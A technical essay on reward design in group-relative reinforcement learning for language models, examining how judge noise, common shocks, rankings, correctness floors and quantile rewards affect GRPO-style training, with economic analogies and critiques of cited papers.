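In a group of eight, each response has seven peers, and comparing reduces the error variance if the shock's variance is more than 0.29 times that of the individual noise. If the two variances are equal ($C = 1$), comparing reduces the error variance from 2.00 to 1.29. If the judge is very steady and the prompts are equally hard ($C = 0.1$), comparing raises it from 1.10 to 1.29.

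With one peer and no differences in quality, the condition becomes $C > E$, as Lazear and Rosen found. With many peers, the threshold approaches zero, consistent with Green and Stokey's result for large groups. GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group, including the response being scored, but for $n$ peers this only multiplies every difference by $n/(n+1)$, or 7/8 in a group of eight.

Subtracting the whole peer mean is rarely the best choice. If the program subtracts only a share $b$ of it, the error variance is

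$$E + (1-b)^2\,C + b^2\,\frac{E+Q}{n}$$

which is smallest at $b = C / \left(C + (E+Q)/n\right)$. With seven peers and $C = 1$, the best share is 0.78 and the error variance falls to 1.22. With $C = 0.1$, the best share is 0.26 and the error variance is 1.07, lower than with either no comparison or a full one. This is Holmstrom's point in numbers, since the peers' scores deserve weight only as far as they reveal the shock. GRPO and ranking always compare fully.

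Full comparison is probably the right default for most training data. Prompts vary widely in difficulty, and that variation alone is likely to push $C$ well above 0.29 when $E$ and $Q$ are 1.

A common shock never changes the order of the responses within a group, but it can still harm the program's updates. If the program subtracts nothing from the rewards, a lenient judge pushes up the probability of every response in the group, good or bad. These pushes cancel out over many samples, but they add noise to each update.

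### A field test in executive pay

Tice (2024), in *The Role of Common Risk in the Effectiveness of Explicit Relative Performance*, tested the same trade-off on companies that tie executives' pay to results relative to other companies. The model predicts that comparison helps when it removes a large amount of common risk, because the gain must exceed the noise that the peers add. Consistent with this, companies with relative pay did better than similar companies without it when they were highly exposed to common risk and their chosen peers removed much of that risk.

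Tice (2015), in *The Effect of Relative Performance Evaluation*, an earlier account of this research, used the pay plans that American companies had to disclose from 2006 to 2012. Companies with relative pay did not generally earn higher returns for shareholders, but those whose peers shared much of their risk did, and their advantage grew with the amount of shared risk.

These are associations, and companies choose their own pay plans. A well-run board might choose suitable peers and also make better decisions in general, which would produce the same pattern. But that wouldn't obviously make the benefit grow with common risk, so the evidence still favours the theory.

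Relative pay was also associated with greater risk-taking in the companies where it worked. Tice sees this as a benefit because these companies were also less likely to underinvest. *Relative versus Absolute Performance Evaluation and CEO Decisionmaking* interprets a similar finding less favourably. When companies switched from absolute to relative pay, their company-specific risk rose compared with companies that didn't switch, and it fell when companies switched back. On this view, chief executives paid by comparison have a reason to make their companies less like their peers.

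### Which shocks GRPO already removes

A change of judge version is another common shock in training, like a hard prompt or a lenient judge. If an engineer replaces the judge halfway through, every score may move up or down from that step on, but the same version normally scores all the responses in a group.

Subtracting the group's mean removes any shock that adds the same amount to every score, even when the rewards are absolute, so ranking the responses gives no further protection against such shocks.

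GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels a change of scale in the judge's scores. If a new version of the judge spreads its scores half as widely, the differences from the mean and the standard deviation both halve, so the advantages stay the same. In versions of GRPO that skip this division, a change of scale also changes the advantages. The table shows four responses under several changes in the judge.

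| Change in the judge | Scores | Minus the mean | Standardised (GRPO) | Ranked reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 5, 6, 9 | −2, −1, 0, +3 | −1.07, −0.53, 0, +1.60 | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 |
| Takes 2 points off every score | 2, 3, 4, 7 | −2, −1, 0, +3 | −1.07, −0.53, 0, +1.60 | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 |
| Halves every score | 2, 2.5, 3, 4.5 | −1, −0.5, 0, +1.5 | −1.07, −0.53, 0, +1.60 | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 |
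| Gives 7 where it used to give 9 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | −1.5, −0.5, +0.5, +1.5 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 |

Only the last change affects GRPO's advantages, because it removes an outlier. Ranks stay the same as long as the judge keeps the responses in the same order and creates no new ties. Ranking therefore adds protection that ordinary GRPO lacks against outliers and uneven stretching or shrinking of the score scale. It also protects against uniform changes of scale, which affect versions of GRPO that only subtract the mean.

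This narrows the claim that comparison makes rewards robust to an inconsistent judge. If the judge is inconsistent in the sense of being generous to one prompt and strict on the next, GRPO with plain scores already corrects for it. A tournament's extra judge calls need some other justification, such as reducing the random errors that differ between responses in the same group, and how ranking affects those errors is a separate question.

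Economists have also asked how lenient an evaluator must be before a tournament becomes cheaper than separate contracts. In a model by Fleckinger and colleagues, the employer sometimes sees two successes when both workers have failed. If a worker who makes an effort succeeds half the time and the two results are independent, the tournament is cheaper only when the employer makes this mistake in more than two thirds of double failures. If the results have a correlation of 0.4, the threshold falls to 59%. These figures don't transfer to training, because the employer in the model cannot fine the workers and does not subtract an average. But they do show that a shared bias can be too small to justify paying by rank.

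### Shocks that hit some responses harder

All of these cancellations depend on the shock moving every response equally. Drake and Martin (2019), who studied executive pay, say this requires peers to face similar shocks and to have a similar ability to respond to them. The second requirement is easy to miss in training, because responses to the same prompt seem to face identical conditions.

To allow for differences, give each response its own exposure $\lambda_i$ to the shock, so that its score is $s_i = q_i + \lambda_i c + e_i$. Comparing two responses then gives

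$$s_i - s_j = (q_i - q_j) + (\lambda_i - \lambda_j)\,c + (e_i - e_j)$$

A shock cancels out of a comparison only if it affects both responses equally. Suppose an agent's search tool becomes unreliable, and each search lowers a response's score by 0.02 points on average. A response that would have scored 0.70 but makes six searches now gets 0.58. Another response in its group that would have scored 0.65 and makes one search gets 0.63. The order has reversed, and the resulting ranking is the same as if the second response were actually better.

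The variance condition shows how much damage this does. If exposures average 1 across responses, have variance $V$, and are unrelated to quality, comparison with $n$ peers leaves part of the shock, with variance $CV(1 + 1/n)$. With $C = 1$, $V = 0.5$ and seven peers, that variance is 0.57. A larger group doesn't help much, because the remaining variance never falls below $CV$.

Comparison can still be better than an absolute score, because the shock affects an absolute score in full. Unequal exposure limits how much a comparison can achieve, but it only raises the threshold from $(E+Q)/n$ to $(E+Q)/(n-V)$, or from 0.29 to 0.31 in this example, so it does little to weaken the case for comparing.

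A lasting shock is more serious than a temporary one. If a new judge version adds 0.1 points to any response with a table, those responses gain an advantage in every group that also contains responses without tables. The errors always favour tables, so a larger sample doesn't average them out, and training makes tables more common whether or not they help the reader. Absolute scores have the same problem, and neither centring nor ranking solves it.

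### The loss of level

Suppose an update improves every response to a prompt by the same amount $d$. The scores become

$$s_i = q_i + d + c + e_i$$

The improvement $d$ and the shock $c$ appear in the group's scores only as a sum, so no calculation on those scores can separate them. A better policy looks the same as an easier prompt or a more lenient judge. Any method that removes the shock by comparing groupmates also removes the improvement.

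Employers have the same difficulty. Yildirim (2026), in *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns*, analyses workers who share both talent and working conditions, so strong results among colleagues may reflect either. Yildirim reports that Adobe, Microsoft and General Electric had moved away from ranking employees by the mid-2010s, partly to avoid penalising talented people in strong cohorts. Google, Meta and Amazon, by contrast, have strengthened such practices since 2022 to raise standards.

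This loss matters less in training when the program keeps the raw scores. When GRPO uses absolute scores, the raw scores still exist after the program subtracts the mean. Engineers can plot their average over thousands of prompts, which evens out differences in difficulty, although a change of judge would still distort the curve. When the judge only picks winners, as in *Tournament-GRPO*, there are no raw scores to plot.

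Losing the level also affects the updates. Even if all eight responses in a group are useless, ranking gives the best of them the same positive advantage as in a good group. This is defensible because making the least bad response more likely is an improvement on average, and early in training there may be nothing better to learn from. But if all eight responses fail in ways that teach nothing about how to succeed, training makes one kind of failure more common.

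### CoRPO's correctness threshold

The same thing can happen with absolute rewards, because GRPO already discards their overall level when it subtracts the group's mean. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a wrong answer has a reward of −1 and the group's mean is −1.125, so the wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.125. A group of eight has this mean if, for instance, seven answers have a reward of −1 and one has −2, in which case all eight are wrong and GRPO makes seven of them more likely.

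Their remedy is to set a floor under the baseline, the number that the program subtracts from each reward. If $\tau$ is the lowest reward that counts as correct and $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean, the advantage is

$$A_i = r_i - \max(\tau, \bar{r})$$

When the group's mean reward is below $\tau$, the program compares each response with $\tau$, so no failed response can have a positive advantage. Once the mean rises above $\tau$, the method is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, and correct responses compete with each other.

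Garg and colleagues also argue that the mean of a small group is too low about half the time, which inflates every advantage in that group. The floor reduces this inflation. On hard tasks it removes overestimation completely, but only because the policy's true average is below the floor, so the method underestimates advantages instead. The training results have to show whether underestimates do less harm than overestimates.

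One plausible reason comes from the simplest policy, in which each response $k$ has its own adjustable number and a higher number means a higher probability $\pi_k$. If response $k$ was not sampled, one update changes its number in proportion to $-\pi_k \sum_i A_i$, where $A_i$ is the advantage of sampled response $i$. GRPO's advantages add up to zero, so unsampled responses keep their numbers. In a failing group, CoRPO's advantages add up to less than zero, so the numbers of unsampled responses rise and the policy becomes more likely to try other responses. This is only a rough guide to real language models, because they share parameters between responses.

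The experiments trained Qwen3-8B to check other models' work. The model read a question with one correct and one incorrect solution, and rated each solution −2, −1, 1 or 2. Its reward was positive if it rated the correct solution higher and negative otherwise, so the threshold between success and failure was zero. In one early batch of GRPO training, 18% of the responses were failures with a positive advantage. The problem therefore does occur in training, but this figure doesn't measure how much harm it does.

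| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO, average accuracy (%) | CoRPO, average accuracy (%) | GRPO, right at least once in 16 tries (%) | CoRPO, right at least once in 16 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1 | 65.5 | 87.8 | 87.2 |
| Coding | Math | 60.2 | 61.7 | 88.8 | 90.1 |
| Math | Math | 63.0 | 61.5 | 89.3 | 88.4 |
| Math | Coding | 47.0 | 47.2 | 83.4 | 83.9 |

Garg and colleagues conclude that CoRPO generalises better, because it scores higher whenever a model is trained on one subject and tested on the other. The pattern is consistent, but the differences are tiny. The tests have 196 coding questions and 157 math questions, so the gain from 88.8% to 90.1% is about two questions. CoRPO also loses as much on the subject it was trained on as it gains on the other.

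The last two columns are also a weak measure of skill at choosing between two solutions. A program that picked its ratings at random would rate the correct solution higher in 37.5% of tries, and would do so at least once in 16 tries more than 99.9% of the time. If the test counts accuracy as training did, the models trained on math do slightly worse on coding than a coin toss, so that row is weak evidence about either method. CoRPO's analysis of the baseline is convincing, but its evidence that the remedy trains better models is not yet convincing.

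### Does a floor bring the shocks back?

When the floor applies, the advantage is $r_i - \tau$. If the reward comes from a judge, this equals $q_i + c + e_i - \tau$, which includes the whole common shock $c$. The shock also affects whether the floor applies, because leniency raises the group's mean. One example has four responses, a scale from 0 to 10 and a pass mark of 5.

| Judge | Scores | Minus the group's mean | With the floor at 5 |
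|---|---|---|---|
| As usual | 3, 4, 4, 5 | −1, 0, 0, +1 | −2, −1, −1, 0 |
| 1.5 points more lenient | 4.5, 5.5, 5.5, 6.5 | −1, 0, 0, +1 | −1, 0, 0, +1 |
| 1.5 points stricter | 1.5, 2.5, 2.5, 3.5 | −1, 0, 0, +1 | −3.5, −2.5, −2.5, −1.5 |

The responses are identical in all three rows. Without the floor, the judge's leniency makes no difference. With the floor, a lenient judge gives the best response a positive push, while a strict judge gives the same response a negative push, larger than the one the worst response gets from the lenient judge. So the floor brings shocks back, both in groups where it already applies and in groups that a shock pushes across it. Groups that stay well above the floor are still protected.

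Lazear and Rosen recognised that when a worker misses a fixed standard, the employer often can't tell whether the worker did too little or the whole firm had a bad year. Kvaløy and Olsen (2014) found that in one setting the best scheme is a tournament with a threshold, and that the threshold should depend on relative performance when workers' outputs are correlated. A threshold that moves with peers' performance removes part of the shared shock, but also part of the information about absolute performance.

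CoRPO's experiments avoid the worst of this because the reward depends on known correct answers, not on a judge who could become more lenient during training. Prompt difficulty does affect the advantages again, since hard questions now produce mostly negative ones, but this is by design. Garg and colleagues limit their guarantee to tasks where correctness is objective, and even there they describe the choice of threshold as an open question.

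For travel plans or research reports, a floor is safest where a program can check it, for example whether the plan keeps to the budget or the report is complete. The judge can then rank the responses that pass, and its leniency affects neither step. A floor on overall quality also requires measuring the judge's leniency, which the program could do by having the same judge score a few responses of known quality to the same prompt. If the scores of these responses rise, the judge has changed, and if only the policy's scores rise, the policy has probably improved.

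## Does ranking reduce the judge's noise or amplify it?

Judge noise moves each score separately, so comparing responses doesn't cancel it as it would a shock common to all the scores. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly scored responses to a single query, one response's scores varied about as much between rounds as different responses' scores varied within a round.

The noise problem is even larger than this suggests, because the spread within one round already includes noise. The variance within a round is $Q + E$, where $Q$ is the variance of quality and $E$ is the variance of the noise. If $E$ is close to that total, $Q$ must be small, and most of the visible differences between the responses are noise.

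### How common is noise of this size?

A single query is too small a sample to settle this. *ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 1,000 prompts. A small model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and a judge, Qwen3-30B, scored every response from 1 to 10 in each of 16 rounds. Agreement between rounds was measured with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every round puts the eight responses in the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median W across prompts was 0.614.

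This corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.59 between two rounds. If quality and noise are both normally distributed, the standard deviation of the noise is about 80% of that of the real differences between responses. "Real" here only means differences in the judge's average score, which may itself be wrong.

Part of the noise probably came from the judge's instruction to give the lowest score, 1, to any response that broke any of five requirements. A high score could drop to 1 if the judge's judgment on a single requirement changed between scorings. The standard deviation of a response's scores reached about 4.5 points, roughly what an even split between 1s and 10s would produce.

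The judge also sampled its answers at temperature one. Setting the temperature to zero can make repeated scores agree, but it doesn't remove the underlying problem. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied travel plans that must suit several people with conflicting wishes. They made 55 versions of each of 60 plans, changing the wording, order or layout but not the content.

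At temperature zero, Gemini-3-Flash always gave the same score to the same text, so scoring a text twice would reveal no noise. But its scores for different versions of a good plan for eight travellers had a variance of 1.46, or a standard deviation of 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. Responses in the same group always differ in wording, so these errors enter every comparison between them.

### The chance of a wrong order

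Suppose response $i$ is better than response $j$ by a true gap $d$, and each score has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The observed gap is

$$s_i - s_j = d + (e_i - e_j)$$

The difference between the two errors has variance $2\sigma^2$. The judge's scores put the responses in the wrong order when this difference falls below $-d$, which happens with probability

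$$P(\text{wrong order}) = \Phi\left(\frac{-d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| True gap | Chance of a wrong order (%) |
|---|---|
| $0.1\sigma$ | 47 |
| $0.5\sigma$ | 36 |
| $\sigma$ | 24 |
| $2\sigma$ | 8 |
| $3\sigma$ | 2 |

This is why the problem gets worse during training. Zhang and colleagues argue that a policy's responses become more alike as it improves, so the gaps in quality shrink while the noise remains. If quality has standard deviation $q$ among the policy's responses to a prompt, and the judge's noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of misordering two random responses is $\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(\sigma/q)$. This is 15% when $q$ is twice the noise, 25% when the two are equal and 42% when $q$ is a quarter of the noise. The same judge can therefore order most pairs correctly early in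 training and do little better than chance later.

At the median level of noise that Patel and colleagues measured, the chance is about 22%.

GRPO compares a response with its group's mean, not with a single opponent, so what matters first is whether the advantage has the right sign. Zheng and colleagues give the probability of this for a response whose true quality is one standard deviation from the group's mean:

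$$P(\text{correct sign}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}}}{\sqrt{1-1/N}}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the group size, and SNR (the signal-to-noise ratio) is the variance of quality in the group divided by the variance of the noise. The factor $1-1/N$ appears because the mean includes the response's own error, so subtracting the mean removes some of that error.

In a group of eight, when noise and quality have equal variances, the sign is correct 86% of the time. If the noise has four times the variance of quality, this falls to 70%, so training pushes three in ten of these responses in the wrong direction. Zheng and colleagues call their formula optimistic because most responses are closer to the mean, where noise changes the sign more easily.

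### Why small gaps get large advantages

GRPO's division by the standard deviation keeps updates from shrinking when a group's scores are close, so a noisy ordering does more damage than it otherwise would. Suppose one response in a group of eight scores higher than the other seven, which tie. The standard deviation is proportional to the gap, so the gap cancels out. The winner gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, whether the gap is 0.01 points or 5. These figures use $N$ in the denominator of the variance, as in the earlier examples; using $N-1$ gives +2.47 and −0.35.

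Making a reward smaller doesn't help if it is the only thing that varies within the group. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) gives agents a small bonus for predicting what they will observe next, and standardises the rewards of up to 200 steps together. Across a tenfold range of bonus sizes, the amplified values stayed between about 7 and 9 with no trend, and training collapsed every time.

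Dividing by a group's standard deviation scales real differences and noise by the same factor, so the ordering within the group stays as accurate as before. The harm comes from giving more weight to groups with small differences in quality, where noise makes up more of the variance. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1 on two prompts, while quality has a variance of 4 on the first and 0.04 on the second. If the program only subtracts the mean, the second prompt contributes 17% of the total variance of the advantages, and noise makes up 33%. If the program also divides by each group's standard deviation, the second prompt contributes half, and the share of noise rises to 58%.

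*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that leaving out the division made the policy's responses both better and more varied when the scores came from a noisy Bradley-Terry reward model. Leaving it out made little difference with right-or-wrong rewards that contained no noise.

### Pref-GRPO's win rates

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call these inflated values "illusory advantages". Reward models often give similar images nearly identical scores, which makes the standard deviation of the group's scores, $\sigma_r$, small. The size of GRPO's update is proportional to $1/\sigma_r$, so it grows as $\sigma_r$ shrinks. When they trained the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev on such scores, the scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated or unnaturally dark.

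Their method replaces the scores with win rates from a round-robin. The policy generates eight images for a prompt, a preference model picks the better image in each of the 28 pairs, and GRPO's formula turns the win rates into advantages.

The main test is UniGenBench, the paper's own set of 600 prompts. Gemini-2.5-Pro checks whether each image matches its prompt. GenEval is an older test of the same ability.

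| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| Scores from UnifiedReward | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| The same scores, converted to win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from the preference model | 69.46 | 70.53 |
| Win rates with 10% of verdicts flipped | 67.92 | 70.12 |

The conversion, which keeps the judge and changes only the form of the reward, accounts for 0.70 of the 5.84 points that Pref-GRPO gains over plain scores on UniGenBench. The other 5.14 points came when the judge was also changed. Wang and colleagues also report that the conversion alone greatly reduced the drift towards dark images, but they support this with example images rather than a measurement.

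They attribute the benefit partly to win rates varying more within a group than scores do. This can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO then divides the win rates by their own standard deviation, so the advantages have a standard deviation of 1 either way. Win rates do change the extremes. In a group of eight, a single outlying score can produce an advantage of 2.65, while consistent win rates without ties never produce one above 1.53. This limit may be why the drift slowed.

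The last row shows the effect of random errors in the verdicts. Flipping 10% of them at random changes an image's expected win rate from $w$ to $0.1 + 0.8w$. This shrinks the gaps between images' expected win rates but preserves their average order, and GRPO's standardisation undoes most of the shrinkage. The small loss in performance suggests that random mistakes do little harm, but the test doesn't cover consistent errors, such as a judge's preference for dark images.

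### Ranks share the fault

With eight ranks and no ties, the advantages are always ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22. The table shows the largest advantage in three groups whose scores have very different spreads.

| Scores in the group | Minus the mean | Standardised (GRPO) | Ranked, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | +3.50 | +1.53 | +1.53 |
| 5.01, 5.02, … 5.08 | +0.035 | +1.53 | +1.53 |
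| 5.01 once, 5.00 seven times | +0.009 | +2.65 | +1.53 if the program breaks ties at random |

If all eight responses are equally good and the judge must always choose a winner, noise alone decides the order. The top-ranked response still gets +1.53 and the bottom-ranked one −1.53. These errors cancel out over many groups, but in each update they are as large as the rewards for real differences in quality.

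The usual defence of ranks is that the gaps between scores mean little. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey that describes GOPO, points out that a gap of 0.6 points may reflect a real difference between some responses and no difference between others. This is a good reason not to treat gaps as exact measurements, but it doesn't justify ignoring them. When all the scores in a group are almost the same, the model probably has little to learn from them, and ranking hides how close they were.

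### Does a judge compare more reliably than it scores?

If the judge scores each response separately, ranking them by those scores keeps every error in their order. Ranking reduces noise only if the judge makes fewer mistakes when it evaluates the responses together.

There is a plausible reason why it might. A judge that reads two travel plans side by side applies the same standard to both at that moment, so some of its error affects both equally and cancels. If the two errors have a correlation $\rho$, the chance of a wrong order becomes

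$$\Phi\left(\frac{-d}{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

When two responses differ in quality by one standard deviation of the judge's noise, a correlation of 0.5 between the judge's errors on them lowers the chance of ranking the worse one higher from 24% to 16%. But comparing responses also adds errors, such as a preference for whichever comes first, so ArenaRL's program judges each pair in both orders.

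Zhang and colleagues cite decision theory to argue that comparisons are more stable than scores, and Wang and colleagues say the same about images of similar quality. Neither study measured the same judge's error rate on the same responses under both methods. The training results that favour comparison don't settle this either, because more than the method changed. Pref-GRPO's result of 69.46 and the large gain from Niu and colleagues' ranking model were both obtained with a different judge. ArenaRL kept the same judge and criteria, but the judge was given only the final answers when it scored responses separately, and was also given the reasoning and tool calls when it compared them.

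*Tournament-GRPO* is a fairer test, and its results are less favourable to ranking. Comparing all pairs initially did better than absolute scores, but that advantage was gone by the end of the second pass through the training data.

Comparing all pairs in a group of eight responses takes 28 judge calls, enough to score each response three or four times instead. Averaging those scores would lower the chance of misordering two responses separated by a gap of $\sigma$ from 24% to about 9%, if the errors are independent. An experiment that uses 28 calls for comparison but only eight for scoring can't show whether comparison itself is better or just benefits from the extra calls. It is plausible that judges compare more reliably than they score, but the training results don't establish it.

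### Averaging repeated verdicts

The average of $m$ independent scores has noise of $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. When the true scores of two responses differ by $\sigma$, averaging four scores per response reduces the chance of ranking them in the wrong order to 8%, and averaging eight reduces it to 2%. Despite this large reduction in ranking errors, averaging has only a modest measured effect on training.

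Patel and colleagues trained a model with their baseline method, MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean instead of its standard deviation. They collected 1, 8, 16 or 32 scores per response and used the most frequent score as the reward. The model's win rate against its untrained version rose from 53.2% with one score to a peak of 54.6% with 16. The test has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of nearly 2 points, and the gain could be due to chance. RRC's majority votes, which used eight times as many judge calls, added 1.3 points on AlpacaEval2 when responses competed with groupmates and 1.9 points when they competed with anchors.

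Choosing the most frequent score discards information that an average would keep, which may explain part of the weak result. Zheng and colleagues also point out that averaging removes only random error. If a judge consistently gives too much weight to one traveller's wishes, averaging a thousand of its scores won't correct the bias. And if a judge always gives the same score to the same text, repeated calls can help only if the program rewords or reorders the text between them.

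More explicit instructions can help instead. When Gemini-3-Flash scored five set criteria and a program combined the scores with fixed weights, the variance between versions fell from 1.57 to 0.82 for plans involving eight travellers, but rose from 0.45 to 0.70 for plans involving two.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much reducing noise can help. The researchers train models to recommend films, books and music, using replies to requests on Reddit. The standard method rewards a list of titles for matching the suggestions of one person who replied. On film requests, which person the program happened to pick accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages.

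Li and colleagues instead reward a title if anyone who replied had suggested it. Their method reached the standard method's 2,000-step score in 25% to 53% as many steps. In the runs that continued until neither method improved, the final scores were mostly close. This suggests that random noise mainly slows training and has less effect on the final score, although pooling the replies also changes what the policy learns to do.

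### Ties and batch-level scaling

A judge that may declare ties doesn't have to rank responses it can't tell apart. If all eight responses tie, every advantage is zero. Partial ties help less. If one response beats seven that tie with each other, ArenaRL's formula gives the winner a reward of 1 and each of the others 0.43, the average for the places they share. Standardising these rewards brings the advantages back to +2.65 and −0.38. Ties work properly only if the program divides by a fixed number instead of the group's own standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation of a ranking without ties, for example, gives the winner +1.53 and the others −0.22.

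Batch-level scaling divides by the standard deviation of rewards across the whole batch, not within each group, so groups with similar rewards keep small advantages. Li and colleagues compared it with per-group scaling in ten settings, using the standard reward of 1 or 0 for each title. Batch-level scaling did better in four and worse in six. Its results ranged from 0.35 points better to 1.21 points worse on their main measure, the share of suggested titles that appear in the model's list of 20.

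These results are at most weak evidence against batch-level scaling for judge scores, because rewards of 0 and 1 leave little inflation for it to correct. In a group of eight with both values, the standard deviation can only lie between 0.33 and 0.50. Fractional rewards can be inflated much more. If a title's reward is the share of people who suggested it, and only one person in 40 did, per-group scaling can amplify that one vote 40-fold. One training run with such rewards diverged under per-group scaling, while batch-level scaling kept improving. But another model trained normally with per-group scaling once Li and colleagues controlled the length of its lists.

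For rankings without ties, batch-level scaling makes no difference, because every group of the same size has the same standard deviation. The program needs scores or ties to detect a close group.

### Splitting a score into thresholds

Patel and colleagues propose a method called ordinal decomposition. It treats a score from 1 to 10 as a series of pass-or-fail tests, asking whether the response scored at least 2, at least 3, and so on. The program standardises the results of each test within the group and adds them up:

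$$A_i = \sum_{k} \frac{\mathbb{1}\{r_i \ge k\} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{r_i \ge k\}$ is 1 if response $i$ scored at least $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are its mean and standard deviation across the group. A threshold $k$ contributes nothing if all the responses reach it or none do. Afterwards, the program rescales all the advantages in the batch together.

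This makes the reward depend on the size of the gap again. If one response scores 6 and seven score 5, one test separates them, and the winner gets +2.65. If the winner scores 10 instead, five tests separate them, and it gets +13.23. GRPO gives the winner +2.65 in both cases.

The method also protects the other responses in a group when the judge badly misscores one. Suppose eight responses deserve 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9, but the judge mistakenly gives one of the 7s a score of 1. Under GRPO, the mistake shrinks the difference in advantage between a 9 and a correctly scored 7 from 2.56 to 0.83. Under ordinal decomposition, the difference stays at 4.37 before the batch is rescaled. The misjudged response is still penalized heavily, with an advantage of −17.7, because it fails six extra tests. To limit this penalty, one version of the method gives little weight to tests far below the group's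 median score.

That version raised the average score over three tests from GRPO's 46.9 to 48.1 with one policy, and from 44.2 to 44.9 with another. The larger gains in the abstract, up to 14.8% on a test of factual accuracy, are relative to MaxRL. On that test, the score rose from MaxRL's 14.2 to 16.3, but GRPO scored 19.0 with the same policy. The gains are small, and each setting has only one reported result. But the method needs no extra judge calls and corrects a fault that ranking does not.

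### Skipping groups and the small-group bias

A program can also skip uninformative groups. DAPO skips a group when every answer gets the same mark. With judge scores, a program could skip any group whose scores spread no wider than the judge's estimated noise. This would remove many uninformative groups, but a group of equally good responses would still pass the filter when the judge's errors happen to be large, and such groups are the most misleading.

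*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related effect with right-or-wrong rewards. Suppose the policy answers a hard question correctly 10% of the time. In a group of eight, all the answers are wrong 43% of the time, and GRPO learns nothing from them. Every other group has at least one correct answer, so its mean reward is at least 0.125, and these means average 0.176 instead of the true 0.10. GRPO uses the group mean as its baseline, so the advantages in these groups are too low on average. On easy questions the reverse happens.

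The effect is common in small groups. Yang and colleagues consider groups of at most eight answers that include both right and wrong ones, and assume that all success rates are equally likely. They show that the advantages are then too low more than 63% of the time on questions with a success rate below one half, and more than 78% of the time on questions with a success rate below one quarter. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias.

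The title overstates the problem. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the group's mean is correct on average over all groups. The skipped groups would have contributed zero to the update, so leaving them out doesn't change its average direction. If the program only subtracts the mean, the average update in groups of eight is exactly 7/8 of what a perfect baseline would give, whether the questions are hard or easy.

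The proposed remedy tracks the policy's accuracy over earlier batches and gives more weight to hard questions and less to easy ones. It reportedly improved the results of GRPO and several variants on five mathematics tests. Training on hard questions may be more useful at that stage anyway, so the improvement doesn't show that the bias was harmful.

Yang and colleagues extend the analysis to continuous scores, where skipping groups whose scores vary little can also shift the average baseline. Rankings without ties avoid this bias, because their mean reward is always one half and the program never skips a group. But every group then produces a full-sized update, even when the judge could not tell the responses apart.

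## What happens when the comparison set is fixed before training?

If the program collects a bank of responses to each prompt before training, these stored responses don't improve with the policy the way groupmates do, so the average reward can rise above one half.

### The quantile reward

Suppose the starting model wrote ten responses to a prompt, and a reward model scored them 3.1, 4.0, 4.4, 5.2, 5.5, 6.0, 6.3, 6.9, 7.4 and 8.2. A new response that scores 6.5 beats seven of them, so its quantile reward is 0.7. With $M$ stored scores $r_1,\dots,r_M$, the reward of a response that scores $r$ is

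$$\hat F_{\mathrm{ref}}(r) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{r_j \le r\}$$

This estimates $F_{\mathrm{ref}}(r)$, the chance that a fresh response from the starting model to the same prompt would score no higher than $r$.

The formula only counts stored scores, so the reward stays at 0.7 if all eleven scores are doubled, squared or changed in any other way that keeps them in order. A rank within a group has this property too, but unlike a quantile reward, it depends on which other responses the policy writes in that training step.

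The quantile reward also has the same scale on every prompt, easy or hard. By definition, 30% of the starting model's responses fall in its own bottom 30%, and the same holds for any other percentage. If no scores tie, the true quantiles of its responses are therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29.

### Why progress becomes visible

The table compares the average rewards earned against groupmates and against stored responses as the policy improves. It assumes that scores are normally distributed and that training raises the policy's mean score without changing the spread.

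| Improvement, in standard deviations of the starting model's scores | Average reward against groupmates | Average reward against stored responses | Responses that beat all ten in a bank (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 32 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 66 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 90 |

The average reward against stored responses rises as the policy improves, but by less at each step. The first step adds 0.26 and the third adds 0.06.

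This measure of progress is valid only if the scoring stays the same. If the judge becomes one point more lenient after scoring the bank, the response that scored 6.5 gets 7.5, and its quantile reward rises from 0.7 to 0.9 even though the response is no better. The program can prevent this by scoring the bank again whenever the judge changes. A judge that compares two responses directly applies its current standard to both, so the stored responses don't need rescoring.

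### How a known distribution simplifies training

Matrenok and colleagues use the even spread of quantile rewards to solve a technical problem. Their method, Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), aims for a high average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The ideal policy for this goal has a known form:

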